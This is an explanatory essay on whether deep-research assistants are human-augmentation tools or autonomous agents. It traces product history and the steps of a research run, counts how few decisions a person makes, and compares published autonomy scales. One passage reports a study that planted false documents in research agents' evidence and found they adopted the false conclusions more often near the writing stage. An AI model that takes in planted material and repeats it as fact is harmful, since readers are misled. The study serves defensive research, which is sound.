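# Deep-research assistants: augmentation tools or autonomous agents?

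## What deep-research assistants are and why their classification matters

Deep research is a feature of ChatGPT, Gemini and several other AI chatbots. One Useful Thing's *The End of Search, The Beginning of Research*, an essay by an academic who studies startups, illustrates what it does with an early request, made within days of OpenAI's launch of the feature in February 2025. The academic asked ChatGPT when a startup should stop exploring and begin to scale. The request was for an answer based on academic research, preferably good papers and randomised trials, that dealt with shaky definitions and conflicts between common wisdom and the research. After asking some clarifying questions, ChatGPT searched and read for five minutes, showing its progress on the screen, and returned a 13-page draft of 3,778 words with six citations. The academic followed links in the draft, which often led straight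 to the quoted passage, and saw no errors. The academic would have liked a few more sources, but would have been satisfied with the draft from a beginning PhD student.

A deep-research assistant is an AI product that plans, searches, reads and writes a cited report from one request, without step-by-step direction. A run is everything the assistant does between receiving the request and returning the report. In the startup example, the person chose the question and judged the draft, while the assistant picked the searches, chose which papers to cite, and stopped when it had enough material. Some people would call the assistant a tool for thinking and others would call it a worker. The makers of these products use both descriptions, sometimes on the same page.

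### Augmentation, automation and autonomy

The idea that computers should strengthen human thinking took shape in the early 1960s. *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by the psychologist Licklider (1960), proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and evaluate the results, while machines do the routine preparatory work. The evidence came from one person, Licklider himself, who logged his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one task, he compared six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way, so he spent several hours making the figures comparable and then a few seconds comparing them.

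By that description, a deep-research assistant looks like the machine Licklider wanted, since most of a run consists of finding and collating. But Licklider expected people to remember that somebody had done relevant work and roughly where it had appeared, and gave the machine a "clearly secondary status" in recognising relevance. An assistant that picks the papers worth citing has taken over much of that job. Licklider also wanted machines to help people formulate their questions in quick exchanges, and complained that users of the day had to hand over a finished problem and come back later for a printout. Submitting a request and leaving it alone until the report arrives is closer to that practice, though the wait is now minutes.

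In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Engelbart (1962) defined augmenting a person's intellect as raising their capability to approach a complex problem, to comprehend it as far as they need to, and to derive solutions. A machine that gives its user a solution but no better understanding of the problem therefore meets only part of the definition. Engelbart's example is an architect working with a computer "clerk". The architect tries out layouts, sets the thickness of the walls and moves the building around on its hillside. The clerk redraws the view and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

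Engelbart also used the term "executive capability" for the work of calling up the right sub-task at the right moment, which includes planning, selecting and supervising. He traced it to habit, learned method, intuition and even prejudice, which in 1962 meant it came from the person. A deep-research assistant does much of the planning and selecting itself.

Augmentation means using a machine to help a person judge better while the person still does the judging, whereas automation means using a machine in the person's place. Licklider had already seen a condition between the two in the large control systems of the 1950s. He wrote that the remaining operators were there "more to help than to be helped", mostly doing jobs that engineers had found infeasible to automate.

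The word "agent" causes more confusion. One Useful Thing defines an agent as "an AI that is given a goal and can pursue that goal autonomously", so it calls deep research a narrow agent, meaning one that specialises in a single kind of task. This definition conflates autonomy and agency, which can vary independently. Autonomy is the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Agency is the range of actions the system can carry out, however closely someone supervises it. A program that reads web pages all night unattended has a lot of autonomy but little agency. The reverse is true of a program that can send email and move money but needs its user's approval before every step.

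### The products from 2024 to 2026

Google released the first product called Deep Research on 11 December 2024 and offered it to paying subscribers. *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) gives the example of a graduate student who has to learn quickly about sensors for self-driving cars. Gemini drew up a research plan and began searching only after the user had revised or approved it.

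OpenAI followed with deep research on 2 February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), a run took 5 to 30 minutes, and the underlying model learned to plan a search and backtrack through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on hard browsing tasks. At first, only subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan had access, with up to 100 requests a month. By late April, free users could make five requests a month.

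Competitors arrived within weeks. The AI search company Perplexity launched its version on 14 February with up to five free queries a day, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has its own ‘Deep Research’ tool now too* (2025). United Nations University's *Deep Research Revolutionizing Information Synthesis with AI* dates the launch of Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, to 17 February. Microsoft announced Researcher, a similar tool in its office software, in March, and Anthropic added Research to its chatbot Claude in April. Anthropic's version can search a user's email, calendar and documents as well as the web. The course notes *Deep Research mode* report that its runs take from a couple of minutes to roughly 45.

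After the third launch, the programmer Willison (2025) concluded that the Google, OpenAI and Perplexity products all did effectively the same thing, which was to gather information from many websites and turn it into a report. That holds for the general design, but the quality differed a good deal in the first months. One Useful Thing found that Google's version seemed to collect its documents all at once and summarise them in less depth, while OpenAI's followed leads from one source to the next.

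Since then, the products have gained more user controls and broader capabilities. In late 2026, a ChatGPT user can edit the research plan before the search begins, watch the run and interrupt it, according to OpenAI's help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*. The assistant can read from connected apps such as Google Drive but does not use them to change anything. Google's consumer version can draw on a user's Gmail, Drive and Chat, and Google's *Gemini Deep Research* says the user can switch off the computer while it works. For software developers, Haas and Tadepalli (2026) introduced a version for background work in *Deep Research Max*. Their example is a nightly job that starts automatically and has due diligence reports ready for a team of analysts by morning.

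The companies behind these products have also built broader ones. In July 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent. McNeal (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job* that it gathers context across apps and files, can work for hours, and produces documents, spreadsheets and web apps. OpenAI advises people to use ordinary chat for an answer or an explanation, and Work for a task with a clear outcome, such as a brief or an analysis. In *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, Willison (2026) called this advice almost entirely useless because he had used ordinary chat for all of those tasks for years. In September, OpenAI went further and presented agents that take on "ongoing responsibilities" (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026). A general office agent can now produce a cited report among many other things, so it has become hard to say which products count as deep-research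 assistants.

### How the makers describe them

The companies' own phrases pull in two directions.

| Source | On the machine's independence | On the person's control |
|---|---|---|
| Citron, December 2024 | "does the hard work for you" | "Under your supervision" |
| OpenAI, February 2025 | "agent that can do work for you independently" | "easy to reference and verify the information" |
| Haas and Tadepalli, April 2026 | "autonomous research agent" | "granular control over the investigation's scope" |
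| Google, product page, 2026 | "autonomously searches" | "You're in control of the plan" |

Both columns can be true because they mostly describe different stages. The assistant works independently while it researches. Google promises users control over the plan before the search begins, and OpenAI originally promised that they could check the report after it arrives. Both companies also use the word "partner", which could describe a tool or a colleague. OpenAI's *Research with ChatGPT* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "helpful research partner", and Google hopes for "a true collaborative partner".

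OpenAI's promise that reports will be "easy to verify" doesn't ensure that readers will verify them. In its launch announcement, the company warned that the system could invent facts, struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour, and convey uncertainty badly. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a training page, accordingly tells users to validate key claims and inspect citations. The company leaves the final judgement to users, as Licklider would have, and depends on them to exercise it.

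Slogans also change faster than products. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* still included the phrase "all while keeping you in control", and users following its instructions chose which connected apps the assistant could read. The later version omits the phrase, and eligible apps are now available automatically. Both versions include the editable plan. Of the two changes, the one in app access matters for classification, and a reader who tracked only the slogan would miss it.

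### What hangs on the answer

One proposal in AI policy is to speed up the development of tools that support human judgement relative to autonomous agents. It applies the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of differential technological development, which is that people who cannot stop a technology may still be able to influence which parts of it arrive first. Proponents argue that autonomous agents could do harm before anyone notices, and that better tools for research and judgement would help people notice it.

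Anyone who follows the proposal has to sort products into augmentation tools and autonomous agents, and deep-research assistants are hard to place. A foundation that funds judgement tools must decide whether a better literature-search assistant qualifies. If it decides wrongly, its money speeds up the technology it hoped to outpace. Regulators face the opposite risk. Duties written for autonomous agents could fall on a product that only reads web pages, and slow down something the proposal wants more of. Buyers also need to classify these products. A ministry that lets its staff use assistive software freely but requires sign-off for agents needs to know which rule applies before anyone opens an account.

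Even when a funder classifies these tools correctly, money for a better research assistant may also buy a better agent. OpenAI trained deep research with the same reinforcement learning methods it had used for o1, its first reasoning model, and described the result as a step towards artificial general intelligence. At launch, it already planned to combine deep research with Operator, its agent for taking actions on websites. How much a grant improves agents probably depends on what it pays for. A grant for checking citations should improve them less than one for training models to work alone for longer.

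### Three positions

People who classify the assistants as augmentation point out that a person asks the question and reads the report, which changes nothing until somebody acts on it. The trade publisher Information Today draws the boundary at this point, separating deep research, which searches, compares and synthesises, from "agentic research", which can add autonomy and action such as running code or filling in spreadsheets. One Useful Thing calls the product an agent, yet expects experts' judgement to matter more as they move from doing the work to orchestrating and validating it. The boundary is not exact, since OpenAI's version could already run code at launch. A more serious difficulty is that the position depends on someone examining the report. If nobody does, a person still receives it, but no one performs the evaluation that Licklider assigned to the human.

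The case for autonomy rests on the middle of the process, when the machine does Engelbart's executive work, choosing what to look for next and when to stop, while the user does something else. OpenAI's leaders described the product in these terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research aims to compress hours of online research into minutes* quotes the company's co-founder Greg Brockman calling it an "extremely simple agent", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, estimating that it could handle "a single-digit percentage of all economically valuable tasks in the world". Altman's estimate counts work the machine does and doesn't measure how much better people think. With a nightly schedule, the user doesn't even have to ask each day. Haas and Tadepalli also present the reports as a first step in longer automated pipelines, where the next reader may be another program. But the freedom to choose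 searches is narrow, because the user still makes the decision that the research is for, as a minister does after sending a researcher to the archives for a week.

The remaining position, which draws support from Engelbart and Licklider, is that the two-way choice is a mistake. Engelbart credited the amplified intelligence to the whole system of a trained person with their language, tools and methods, not to any one component. Licklider expected the contributions of people and machines to blend so completely in many operations that nobody could separate them neatly. A more practical version starts from how people use the products. A scholar may edit the plan and open every citation, while a firm with the same subscription forwards the morning's report unread. On this view, the thing to classify is the set-up, which includes the product, its settings, its connections and the use people make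 of its reports. This is harder to act on, because a funder can seldom control how strangers will use a product and a regulator has to write a definite rule. The position helps them only if somebody can name the features that make a set-up an autonomous agent rather than an augmentation tool.

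## How a research run works and where a person can step in

The simplest way to find those features is to follow one run and note who makes each decision. The run below starts with a vague request from *Gemini Deep Research agent*, a Google guide for software developers: "Do some research on Google TPUs." TPUs are chips that Google designs for AI. The person's messages come from the guide, but the searches are invented for illustration.

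### From request to report

The person chooses the topic and the wording. Here the wording leaves most of the report unspecified, since a historian, an investor and a chip designer could all have typed that sentence, and each would need a different report.

Some assistants respond to a request with questions. The system decides whether to ask and what to ask, and the person decides how to answer. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Isa Fulford, one of the two leaders of deep research at OpenAI, explained that people seldom put all the necessary detail into their first message, and the team wanted users to get a satisfactory report after a long wait. Some users were already working on their requests with another OpenAI model and submitting them only when they were happy with them.

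The system then drafts a plan, typically a list of sub-questions. In Google's example, the person asks for more on how TPUs differ from competitors' hardware and less on the history. The system redrafts the plan, the person approves it, and the search begins.

From here on, the system makes nearly all the decisions. It writes the queries, perhaps one about the memory of the newest TPU and another about the memory of a rival chip. Each query returns a ranked list of results, with a title, address and short extract for each, and the system chooses which pages to open. It may rely on the extracts without opening any pages, which *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists among the errors of AI search agents.

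The plan a person approves can change during the run. If two pages give different speeds for the same chip, for example, the system may investigate the discrepancy, which adds a sub-question that the person never saw. Google says its model reviews what it has gathered at each step for gaps and inconsistencies, and balances completeness against computing power and the user's waiting time. Neither Google nor OpenAI describes a second round of approval for the revised plan, although a ChatGPT user who is watching can now interrupt.

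The system also selects what to keep from its reading. A run can take in hundreds of pages, and *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to handle them. Developers can use a model that holds a lot of text at once, have the system summarise its earlier steps, or store its notes in outside files. Summaries save computing but can lose detail. If the two speeds differ because the testers ran the chip under different conditions, that explanation could be lost at this stage, before the report is written.

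When the system determines that it has enough information, it stops searching, outlines and writes the report, and attaches citations to the claims. Google's consumer version reviews its draft several times before the person sees it. The person can influence the writing in advance through the request, where OpenAI advises users to specify the goal, scope, timeframe and output format. Once the report arrives, the person decides which claims to check and what to do about them.

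### The loop in symbols

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, express the process in a few lines of notation. Let sₜ stand for the research state after step t. The state contains the current plan, the evidence so far and any working notes. A policy, written π, is the rule that picks the next action from the current state:

aₜ = π(sₜ₋₁), where aₜ is one of plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise.

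Each action produces an output, oₜ. Searching and reading bring in evidence from outside, while planning, analysing and synthesising produce text of the system's own. An update rule, U, combines the old state, the action and its output into a new state:

sₜ = U(sₜ₋₁, aₜ, oₜ)

After the final step, n, the system generates the report, r, from whatever the state then contains:

r = G(sₙ)

Step 2 of the TPU run might be a search for memory figures. The search returns a list of results, and the new state is the plan plus that list. The policy uses this state to choose step 3, which might be to read the top result or to search again with different words.

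The person does not appear in these equations after the request. Reviewing the plan or interrupting the run means editing the state from outside the loop, and the policy then continues from the edited version. The timing of an intervention matters because, in the last equation, the report depends only on the final state, so the system cannot use evidence it has dropped but can still repeat a false document it has kept. Zhu and colleagues planted false documents at different stages and found that the systems adopted the false conclusion far more often when the document arrived just before the writing. A person who approves the plan and leaves cannot catch such a document until the report is finished.

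Yu and colleagues use a shorter list of actions: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. They treat planning and analysis as happening inside the model between actions. Their version has the advantage of making the decision to stop explicit. In Zhu and colleagues' version, that decision is implicit in the value of n, even though somebody or something has to choose when the research ends.

### Fixed workflows and learned ones

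Developers have two main ways of producing the policy. One is a fixed workflow, in which a programmer sets the order of the steps, such as drafting five sub-questions, running three searches on each, summarising the results and writing the report. Language models fill in the content but cannot change the overall design. Huang and colleagues give the example of the AI Scientist, which automates scientific work by moving from ideas to experiments to a write-up. Fixed workflows are easy to build and understand, but each new kind of task needs its own pipeline.

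Josh Tobin, who led deep research with Fulford, had tried a version of this at a startup. He told Sequoia Capital that the team drew a graph of operations and used language models at some points to choose the next step, within an overall logic written by people. The team could build prototypes quickly this way, but the prototypes broke down in use because nobody could anticipate every situation. The models also made these choices poorly because they had been trained only on tasks that looked similar.

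OpenAI therefore trained the policy with reinforcement learning. It gave a version of its o3 reasoning model a web browser and the ability to run Python code, and set it hard browsing tasks. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times, the developers score the attempts, and the choices made in the better attempts become more likely. An attempt that abandons a dead end will usually score better than one that keeps going, so the model can learn to backtrack without a written instruction. Fulford doubted that any hand-written script could be as flexible, because a researcher has to react to pages the programmer has never seen.

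Fulford and Tobin were promoting a three-week-old product, but their account has some outside support. In One Useful Thing's early comparison, only OpenAI's version seemed to follow leads. But training alone can't explain the gap, because Google also trained its models to break down a problem and plan over many steps.

The reward used in training affects who can be said to have chosen a system's sequence of searches. Nearly all the trained systems for which Huang and colleagues could report a reward used a rule that scores the outcome, while one, SimpleDeepSearcher, used a reward for the process. A score for the outcome leaves the model free to reach it by any sequence of searches, so no person has chosen the sequence, as the developer does in a fixed workflow.

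The user chose it in neither case. A buyer of a product with a fixed workflow can expect a more predictable run, and perhaps a convenient place for an approval step, but no more say over the research. Developers can also combine the two methods by running a trained policy inside limits that a person has set. Fulford recommended the hand-drawn graph for predictable work, and Tobin thought that firm prohibitions, such as a database the model must never touch, belonged in human-written code.

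### One agent or several

A single model can do all the research, or several can divide the work. In a single-agent design, one model plans, searches, reads and writes. Huang and colleagues point out that developers can train such a system from end to end, which helps the planning and searching fit together. But everything depends on how well that one model reasons, and developers can't easily replace or improve one part separately.

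In a multi-agent design, a lead agent splits the question and hands the parts to searchers. For the TPU comparison, one searcher might take memory, another price and another software. Each repeatedly searches and reads pages, then returns its findings to the lead agent, which assigns more work where it detects a gap. The findings then go into a single report. Searchers can work at the same time, so this design suits questions that divide cleanly. Coordinating them is complicated, which makes it hard to train the whole group together.

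Commercial products have adopted parts of this design. In Google's consumer version, a planner and a set of task models share one state, so a run can recover from a failure without restarting. The model determines which sub-tasks can run in parallel and which must wait for others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe a similar change in October to GPT-6 Pro, a model for ordinary chat. It can now assign parts of a task to several agents, and users can open each completed part to see what the agent did.

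When a lead agent delegates searches, it makes decisions that a person reviewing the plan doesn't see. It words each assignment, chooses how many searchers to use and judges whether their answers are good enough. If a searcher passes on only a summary, the lead agent can't notice a qualification that the searcher left out. A reader who doesn't open the citation is then relying on a summary of a summary.

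### Where a person can step in

A person can influence a run at seven points. The table shows which of these OpenAI and Google have offered. A dash means the company did not describe the option in its launch announcement or developer guide.

| Way of stepping in | ChatGPT, February 2025 | ChatGPT, late 2026 | Gemini app, December 2024 | Google's developer version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording the request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
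| Answering clarifying questions | Yes | Sometimes | – | – |
| Reviewing the plan | No | Yes | Yes | Optional, off by default |
| Choosing sources | Could add files | Chosen sites, files and connected apps | No | Can add documents and external tools |
| Interrupting the run | No | Yes | – | – |
| Following up | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checking the report | Citations and a summary of steps | Citations, source list and activity history | Links to sources | Citations; reasoning summaries off by default |

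At first, OpenAI's assistant asked the user questions and then planned by itself, while Google's drafted a plan and asked the user to approve it. Most other systems in Huang and colleagues' survey, including Grok and Manus, did neither and planned directly from the user's first message.

When OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT, users had one exchange with it before the search and could then only watch a sidebar. Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls* reports that the lack of control during a run was a common complaint. About a year after the launch, on 10 February 2026, OpenAI let users interrupt a run with new instructions or sources and restrict the search to trusted websites. The release notes, which MacRumors (2026) quotes, also list the option to "create and edit a research plan before it begins".

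Google's developer version moved in the opposite direction. The 2026 agent added plan review, which Google calls collaborative planning in this version, but developers have to switch it on. They also have to switch on summaries of the agent's reasoning. In the first example in Google's guide, a program submits a request about the history of TPUs, checks every ten seconds whether the agent has finished, and prints the report. Anyone who copies that example gets a one-shot run. Google recommends plan review for complex questions, so it evidently doesn't consider the default best for everything.

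The developer version must also run in the background, so the program starts the task and collects the result later. The stated reason is that research usually takes longer than an ordinary connection stays open, not that the assistant should work more autonomously. Runs with plan review switched on also use background execution, and only the planning setting determines whether a person sees the plan.

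Some of these controls affect more of the run than others. A restriction on sources, set once, applies to every later search. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users can list websites and choose whether the assistant must stay on them or just give them more weight. Interrupting the run can correct a mistake that nobody foresaw during planning, but only if the user is there to see it.

A person can follow up on a finished report by asking questions about it or requesting a new version. The example in Google's guide sends the question "Can you elaborate on the second point in the report?" to an ordinary Gemini model, which answers with the finished research as background. This helps a reader understand the report without repeating the research. OpenAI suggests asking for another version with a different scope, audience or depth, which may require new research.

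OpenAI has also tried to bring these controls to its broader agents. *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announced on 9 September that deep research was available in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users could steer the research as it ran and ask for a presentation, spreadsheet or website instead of a document. The entry was missing from the version of the notes that covered the end of October, so it is unclear whether the feature survived in that form.

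### How many of the decisions a person makes

Google estimates that a typical run of its developer version uses about 80 search queries and costs $1 to $3. Yu and colleagues name three recurring decisions: what to search for, which source to inspect and when to end. If the system opens one page per query, 80 queries involve about 240 such decisions.

In a product with all the controls, a person can make four decisions before the search begins: how to word the request, how to answer the clarifying questions, whether to accept the plan and which sources to allow. These make up less than 2 per cent of the total. In a one-shot run, the person makes only the first, or about 0.4 per cent. Deep Research Max, Google's more thorough version, may use up to 160 queries, which would put the share below 1 per cent even for someone who makes all four decisions.

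These percentages are rough and depend on what counts as a decision. The research systems that Zhu and colleagues tested retrieve ten results for each query. At that rate, 80 queries return 800 results. If leaving a result unopened also counts as a decision, the total comes close to 1,000, and the person's four decisions make up less than 0.5 per cent of it.

Counting decisions also gives each one equal weight. The instruction to compare TPUs with rival hardware could change dozens of later queries, while the choice between two similar web pages may change nothing. An editor who assigns a story and sets its angle makes far fewer decisions than the reporter, but still has a good deal of control over what is published. The small percentages therefore don't prove that the system is in charge, but they do show that nobody using these products directs the research step by step, even with every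 control switched on.

Apart from what they let the user decide, assistants differ in how much of a run they show. With Google's developer version at its default settings, the user may see only the final report and none of the 240 decisions behind it. ChatGPT shows the run as it happens and keeps a history, so a user can later check how the assistant reached a doubtful claim. By then it is too late to redirect the search, but the user can still disregard the claim.

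Even that history leaves a lot out. A typical run of Google's system produces about 60,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of output. The startup report's 3,778 words would be roughly 5,000 tokens. If a Google report were that long, more than nine-tenths of the text the system wrote would be working material, which the person would not receive by default.

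## Where the published scales of autonomy place these products

A person makes only a small share of the decisions, but that doesn't settle whether a deep-research assistant is a tool or an agent. Researchers have published several scales of autonomy, and the assistant's place differs on each, mostly because the scales measure different things. It is in the middle of one five-level scale, is the example of an autonomous agent in another scheme, and would fail the entry test for an index of AI agents.

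### The parts of a job

The oldest of these scales comes from research on how people work with automated machinery. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They distinguished four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The scale rates each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system gets four ratings instead of one. Hospital software, for instance, might detect symptoms and diagnose the illness automatically, while a doctor chooses the treatment and gives it.

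Suppose a company's managers ask an assistant to compare Google's TPUs with a rival's chips so they can choose between them. The assistant does almost all the gathering and analysis, so it rates high on both. The managers then choose the chips and place the order, so the assistant rates low on choosing and on carrying out the choice.

The wording of the request can raise the third rating. If the managers ask which chips they should buy, the assistant's recommendation does part of the choosing, even though they remain free to reject it. The ratings also depend on whose job is being rated. The managers' job is to buy chips, and the report is one input to their judgement. For an analyst whose whole job is to write such reports, the same run replaces the work. The assistant has chosen the sources, settled the conclusions and produced the finished report, so it rates high on all four functions.

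### The step from analysis to choice

The boundary between analysing and choosing may also matter for safety. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely that order matched the order of people's performance. A score of +1 means performance always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

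While the automation worked, people performed better with more of it, with an average score of +0.51 across 16 experiments. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had relied on more automation did worse, with an average of −0.34 across nine experiments. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of the boundary between analysis and choice, the averages were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 when it failed. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people cope much worse with a failure if the machine has been choosing for them. They attributed this to people staying more aware of what is going on when they make the choices themselves.

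If this result holds for research, it favours assistants that compare options over assistants that recommend one. But the −0.90 is weak evidence. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the average comes from those two. The calculation also used only the order of the results and whether each difference was statistically significant, because few of the original papers reported effect sizes.

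In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that the experiments reveal little about skilled work. Only four of the 18 used participants other than students. Among the studies closest to real workplaces, only one tested performance after a breakdown. Its participants were air traffic controllers, and the degree of automation made no difference. Jamieson and Skraaning also tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a realistic simulator. More automation did not change the operators' performance, but it improved their awareness of the plant.

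They would consider abandoning levels of automation altogether, and one of their reasons applies directly to research assistants. Several airlines had ranked their aircraft's automatic features in a fixed order of levels, but later dropped the ranking because pilots could switch the features on independently and in many combinations. Plan review, source restrictions and interruption are also separate controls, and a single level can't describe every combination of them. Wickens, who helped create the four-function model, is more hopeful. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can meet some of the doubts about its use in design.

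Even a sound result might not apply to research assistants. In the experiments behind the −0.90, the automation stopped and the participants had to take over. A research assistant can fail by including a false claim that looks like the true ones around it, and then nothing prompts the reader to take over. The closest measure in the meta-analysis is people's awareness of the situation, which covers cases where they followed wrong advice. Awareness fell somewhat with more automation (−0.29 across 11 experiments), but four experiments found no effect and two found that awareness rose.

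### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the user's role while an agent works. From level 1 to level 5, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and an observer. The paper illustrates each level with the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents at every level, and only the division of work changes.

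At level 1, the user runs the research. The user decides to start with published reports and turn to data later, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises pages on request and completes lines of code. It takes no action that the user hasn't requested or approved.

At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly and divides up the tasks. In the example, the user hands over reading and summarising but keeps the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent hits a paywall, it reports the problem and the user decides to skip the article. The user and the agent can both add to a shared document, and the user can take over the agent's work at any point.

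At level 3, the agent does most of the planning and research. It shows the user a plan and redrafts it in response to comments. Later, it asks which areas of the literature to explore further and checks its references with the user. The user can pause the agent and request changes but can't take over.

A level 4 agent also shows its plan, but only for information. It picks the datasets itself and skips articles it can't open. It asks the user for a password or an access key when it needs one, and before writing, it confirms that an informal document with bullet points is acceptable.

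At level 5, the user submits the request and receives a finished report with data analysis and charts. The agent changes its own plan as it works. The user can only read the agent's activity log or shut the agent down.

Feng and colleagues put Gemini Deep Research at level 3, based on the products and demonstrations that were public in June 2025. They don't explain each placement, but the likely reason is that users can review the research plan. Google's launch announcement described no further consultation after the plan, so the Gemini app offered less consultation than the paper's level 3 example.

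A one-shot run belongs higher on the scale. The automated request in Google's developer guide closely resembles the level 5 story, but not perfectly, because Feng and colleagues reserve level 5 for agents that give the user no means of involvement, and Google's agent lets developers turn on plan review. If a ChatGPT user starts a run and leaves, the run also proceeds much as it would at level 4 or 5, although the user could have interrupted it. When the user edits the plan and watches the search, the same product is at level 3, with an element of level 2 because the user can change the plan directly.

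One product can therefore span several levels, depending on its settings and on whether anyone uses the controls. This fits Feng and colleagues' main argument that autonomy is a design decision and doesn't have to rise with a system's abilities. They put OpenAI's Operator at level 2 because the user could take control, which placed it below Gemini Deep Research even though Operator could act on websites and Gemini's assistant only read them.

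But a low autonomy level doesn't guarantee that a person is involved. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever or whatever issues the request, including another AI system. If a company's purchasing software orders a report and comments on the research plan, the assistant could be at level 3 with no person involved.

### Testing how much help an assistant needs

A funder or regulator who relied on these levels would need a way to check them. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a pass mark. The agent first works alone, and if it passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, it tries again with a standby user who gives the kind of help typical of level 4, such as approving or rejecting actions. Each further round adds the involvement typical of the next level down, until the agent passes. The user keeps a log of the help, and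 the evaluator uses it to assign a level. A level 1 agent would need five rounds, so the evaluator can save money by starting at the level that seems most likely and moving up or down.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an assistant answers 70 per cent of a set of research questions correctly by itself, 70 per cent with a user who only approves its actions, and 85 per cent with a user who comments on its plan. The assistant is at level 3 if the pass mark is 80 per cent, but at level 5 if the pass mark is 65 per cent. With the same controls but a better model that scored 82 per cent alone, it would be at level 5 even with the 80 per cent pass mark.

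The test therefore measures how much help an assistant needs, whereas the levels are supposed to describe how much involvement its designers intended, so the two can differ for the same product. The Gemini app of 2024 didn't search until the user approved its plan, so it would have produced nothing in the first round. If its reports then passed when the user approved every plan without reading it, the test would have put the app at level 4, one above its published level.

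Feng and colleagues want an outside body to use such tests to issue certificates. Each certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its tools and surroundings, and a new tool would require a new certificate. Google's developer version reaches its highest level with plan review switched off, so its certificate would describe a one-shot run even for a customer who reviews every plan.

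### Marks of agency

Other researchers start from the word "agent", which still has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that leading companies emphasise different properties. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires a language model to direct its own process and tool use. A research product that follows steps in an order fixed by a programmer could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

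*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) describes what makes one system more agentic than another, rather than giving a yes-or-no definition. Its example, published almost two years before the first product called Deep Research, is compiling a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers, looks through their bibliographies and takes notes. A more agentic system would need only the topic, and its user would neither have to specify which papers were relevant nor be able to.

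"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" names four characteristics that increase agency, especially in combination. They are the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how (underspecification), affects the world without a human in between (directness of impact), acts as if built or trained to achieve a measurable objective (goal-directedness), and makes decisions that depend on one another over time (long-term planning).

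A deep-research assistant has three of these characteristics to a large degree. It needs almost no instructions, developers can train it towards a measurable objective, and its later searches depend on what the earlier ones found. Its directness of impact is low as long as a person reads the report and decides what to do.

Chan and colleagues also use "autonomy" differently from Feng and colleagues. In Chan's usage, it corresponds most closely to directness of impact, while in Feng's it depends on the user's involvement while the agent works. An unattended run that ends by delivering a report to a manager is low in autonomy by Chan's meaning and high by Feng's.

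*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) used the four characteristics to decide which systems to include in a public database. It excluded any system that was not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which could already search the web and summarise the results. A research assistant would therefore have needed longer planning and greater independence than ordinary AI search to qualify. The index includes 67 systems that were available by the end of 2024.

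A year later, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, set stricter conditions and included only 30 products. Each had to meet four requirements for agency:

- It operates at level 2 or above on the scale of Feng and colleagues.
- It pursues high-level goals and can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself.
- It can handle loosely specified instructions and adapt to new tasks.
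- It has write access and can choose its tools.

A deep-research assistant typically runs dozens of searches, so it easily passes the test of three tool calls. An assistant that only reads would fail the last requirement, and meeting the other three would not make up for that. Staufer and colleagues similarly distinguish browser agents, which can complete transactions, from chat products with web search, which mainly retrieve and summarise.

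The index nevertheless includes deep research as part of larger products. Staufer and colleagues assessed ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as wholes, and their list of 95 candidates has no separate entry for any deep-research feature. They use the feature to show how much autonomy can vary within one product, with ordinary chat at level 1 and deep research at levels 3 to 5. They warn that when a single chat window covers such a range, users may not anticipate which requests will lead to real-world actions.

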